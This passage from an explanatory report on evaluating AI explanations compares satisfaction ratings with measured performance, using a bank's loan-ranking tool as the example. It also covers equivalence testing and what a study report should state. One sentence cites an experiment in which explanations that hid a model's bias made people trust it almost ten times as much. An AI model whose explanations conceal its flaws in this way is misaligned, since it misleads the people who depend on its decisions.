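| Average of the others | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |

The two measures of understanding rose and fell almost together, while acceptance showed no detectable effect. The two measures may have agreed because people rated their understanding just after answering the questions, when they had a fresh idea of what they knew. However, Chromik and colleagues' online participants did not lower their ratings after being tested, so a test may not be enough to bring ratings into line with performance. The questions also partly measured memory, because the explanation had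 disappeared by the time people answered, whereas the bank's officers will have the list on screen.

Faulty explanations may weaken the link between ratings and performance. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted charts, ratings correlated with how well people predicted the AI only in the group whose highlighting was fully accurate. If this is generally true, ratings are least informative when explanations are faulty, which is when the bank most needs a warning. But the analysis was exploratory, and with about 50 people per group, a correlation below about 0.28 would not have been significant, so the other groups may have had a weaker link that the experiment could not detect.

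### Why ratings drift from performance

An explanation that is easy to read, which psychologists call fluent, can make people feel that they understand more than they do. The bank's list is short and uses familiar words, so an officer may feel they know how the tool works after learning only which features it uses. Chromik and colleagues note that people who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. An officer could know that the tool uses both debt and income without realising that it treats the same debt differently at different incomes.

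Effort may explain the reversal in the experiments with meals. People who had to predict the AI's answers had to study its explanations, and they preferred the kind that took less thought. People who made their own decisions could skip the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that these people often accepted the AI's recommendation without working through the ingredients, and perhaps saw the harder explanation as a sign of competence. This is a guess, because they did not measure how much anyone read. When 11 other people thought aloud while deciding, which probably made them pay more attention, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had when predicting the AI's answers.

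Ratings also reflect how well the task went. An officer who has just learned that they got 18 of 20 applications right will probably rate everything on the screen more favourably. The bank can avoid this by collecting ratings before it shows officers their scores.

Politeness can raise ratings too, especially if the developers hand out the questionnaire or officers think their manager will read the answers. Giving the placebic group the same questionnaire in the same way helps, because politeness should raise both groups' ratings about equally.

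Most questionnaires ask people to judge their understanding without first testing it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts about AI models with and without a language model's explanation. With the explanation, they rated their understanding about 0.35 points higher and their trust about 0.26 points higher. These are ratings, so they can't show whether anyone understood the charts better. Misleading explanations can also raise ratings. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when the explanations hid its bias as when they revealed it.

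### The case for ratings

Sometimes satisfaction is the goal. If the bank writes to rejected applicants, it may mainly want them to feel that they got a proper answer, and the applicants have no task on which to measure performance. Officers' satisfaction matters for a more practical reason, which is that they may stop reading a list they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preferences may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI system and its explanations.

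Experts may also be better judges than the lay people in most of these studies. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task, though hardly any of its own participants were experts. This is a reason to give credit officers' ratings more weight, but they can know lending well without understanding how the tool works. In the sleep study, the expert who praised the AI most scored poorly against the consensus.

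Performance tests are also noisy. An officer who is right about 70% of applications in the long run will average 14 out of 20, but chance gives that score a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2. This is as large as the whole spread assumed when planning the bank's study. Differences between officers' scores could therefore be mostly luck, in which case even a perfectly accurate rating of skill would hardly correlate with them. So a weak correlation between individuals' ratings and scores is poor evidence against ratings. Averages over 64 officers vary much less by chance, so the bank should compare groups.

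A performance measure can also be badly designed. Zhong and Negre (2024), in *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, collected 147 responses to a study of six ways of explaining film recommendations. Participants rated a film after reading only the explanation and again after seeing its full details. The researchers considered an explanation more effective the closer the average difference between the two ratings was to zero.

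| Explanation | Average difference | Perceived effectiveness (out of 5) | Seconds to rate the film | Perceived efficiency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the viewer's situation | −0.01 | 3.07 | 8.25 | 2.96 |
| Director or actors | −0.02 | 3.12 | 5.37 | 3.25 |
| Ratings by similar users | 0.10 | 3.33 | 6.89 | 3.49 |
| Share of high ratings | 0.11 | 3.26 | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| Similar to films already watched | −0.18 | 3.47 | 5.99 | 3.72 |
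| Average rating | 0.30 | 2.98 | 4.78 | 3.16 |

People thought similarity to films they had watched was the most effective explanation and the quickest to use, but it came fifth on measured effectiveness and fourth on speed. The rank correlation between measured and perceived effectiveness was about −0.09, so the two were almost unrelated.

The measured differences were not statistically significant, so their order may be mostly chance, and the evidence against ratings is weaker than it looks. The average difference is also a poor measure of effectiveness. If half the participants overrated a film by two points and the other half underrated it by two, the average would be zero, a perfect score. It would have been better to average the sizes of the differences, ignoring their direction. Here, the participants' opinions may have been as good a guide as the measurements.

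### Reading the four combinations

In the table below, "high" means better than the placebic group by enough to matter. For performance, the bank should also compare showing the list with showing no explanation.

| Ratings | Performance | Likely meaning | Next step for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The list helps and officers like it | Check the applications that the tool gets wrong, then try the list in daily work |
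| High | Low | Officers feel informed but decide no better, or worse | Hold the list back. Test whether officers can predict the tool's rankings, and interview those who rated the list highly but scored badly |
| Low | High | The list helps but is tiring, ugly or unwelcome | Use the separate questionnaire items and workload ratings to find the complaint. Change the presentation, keep the content and test accuracy again |
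| Low | Low | The list doesn't help, or officers don't read it | Check whether they read it. If they do, go back to what they need to know and redesign it |

High ratings with low performance are the most dangerous combination because satisfied users are unlikely to complain. A bank that collected only ratings would release the list, and officers might accept more of the tool's mistakes. If ratings were low but performance was high, the bank might drop a list that was preventing bad loans.

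The table assumes that the bank knows which row it is in. Often the data won't settle that.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't "the same"

A result that isn't significant means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one, especially in a small study.

To show that two groups are nearly the same, a researcher can run an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a bound, the smallest difference that would matter. Two tests then check whether the data rule out a difference that large, one test for each direction. The groups count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the bound in both directions.

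Shymanski and colleagues used a bound of half a point on their seven-point scales. The intervals below are calculated from their published test results. Positive numbers favour informative explanations over placebic ones.

| Rating | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.58 | −0.39 to 0.49 | Not shown | Yes |
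| Satisfaction with the practice | 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.83 | −0.09 to 0.75 | Not shown | Not shown |
| How much the explanations helped | 0.44 | −0.07 to 0.96 | 0.01 to 0.88 | Not shown | Not shown |

None of the three differences is significant, but only the one in satisfaction with the agent passes the equivalence test. For the rating of how much the explanations helped, the true difference could be zero or nearly a whole point. This uncertain result isn't proof of equality, so the study can't be summed up as "users couldn't tell the explanations apart".

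Even the equivalence for satisfaction with the agent was barely significant (p = 0.048) and would have failed with a bound of 0.4 points. The choice of bound also affects the study's other claims. Shymanski and colleagues used a bound of half a year for test error and found placebic explanations equivalent to no explanations. But informative explanations reduced error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanations, which is less than the difference they treated as too small to matter.

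The bank should therefore set its bounds before it collects data, because they affect how many officers it needs. If the smallest difference in accuracy that matters to the bank is one application in 20, it needs about 70 officers per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the list has no effect. This is slightly more than the 64 it planned for detecting a difference of that size.

### Why one combined score hides the conflict

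Averaging ratings and performance into one score can hide a conflict between them. Suppose the list raises satisfaction by half a standard deviation and lowers accuracy by the same amount. With equal weights, the combined score would show no change, although the bank would have a popular list that causes bad loans. Other weights would make the same list look good or bad, so choosing the weights would amount to deciding whether the list is good.

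Another problem is that Zhong and Negre's combined score can rank an explanation above one with a higher average mark. For each kind of explanation, they calculated the share of participants who gave each mark from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good") on six qualities, averaged the shares across the qualities, and labelled the explanation with the most common mark. The explanation based on the viewer's situation came out as "very good" because 29% of its marks were fives, although 19% were ones and its average was 3.2. The explanation based on similar films came out as only "good", with an average of 3.6. The score also left out the measured results, so it could not show whether they conflicted with the ratings.

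### What a report must state

A reader can interpret a conflict only if the report gives both sides of it in enough detail. The bank's report should state:

- which measure it chose as the main one before collecting data, and what it compared the list with
- the exact wording of the questionnaire items, and whether officers answered them before or after seeing their scores
- who took part, how many there were in each group, and whom the bank excluded and why
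- the average, spread and confidence interval for each measure in each group, without merging ratings and performance into one number
- accuracy on applications where the tool was right, and separately where it was wrong
- the bound for any claim that two groups are the same, and the reason for choosing it

The central result might read as follows, with invented numbers: "Officers rated the list 4 points higher than the placebic text on a satisfaction scale from 8 to 40 (95% interval 2 to 6). They averaged 13.8 correct decisions out of 20 with the list and 14.0 with the placebic text. The 90% interval for this difference, −0.8 to 0.4, lies within the bound of one application the bank set in advance. On the four applications the tool got wrong, officers averaged 1.2 correct decisions with the list and 1.7 with the placebic text."
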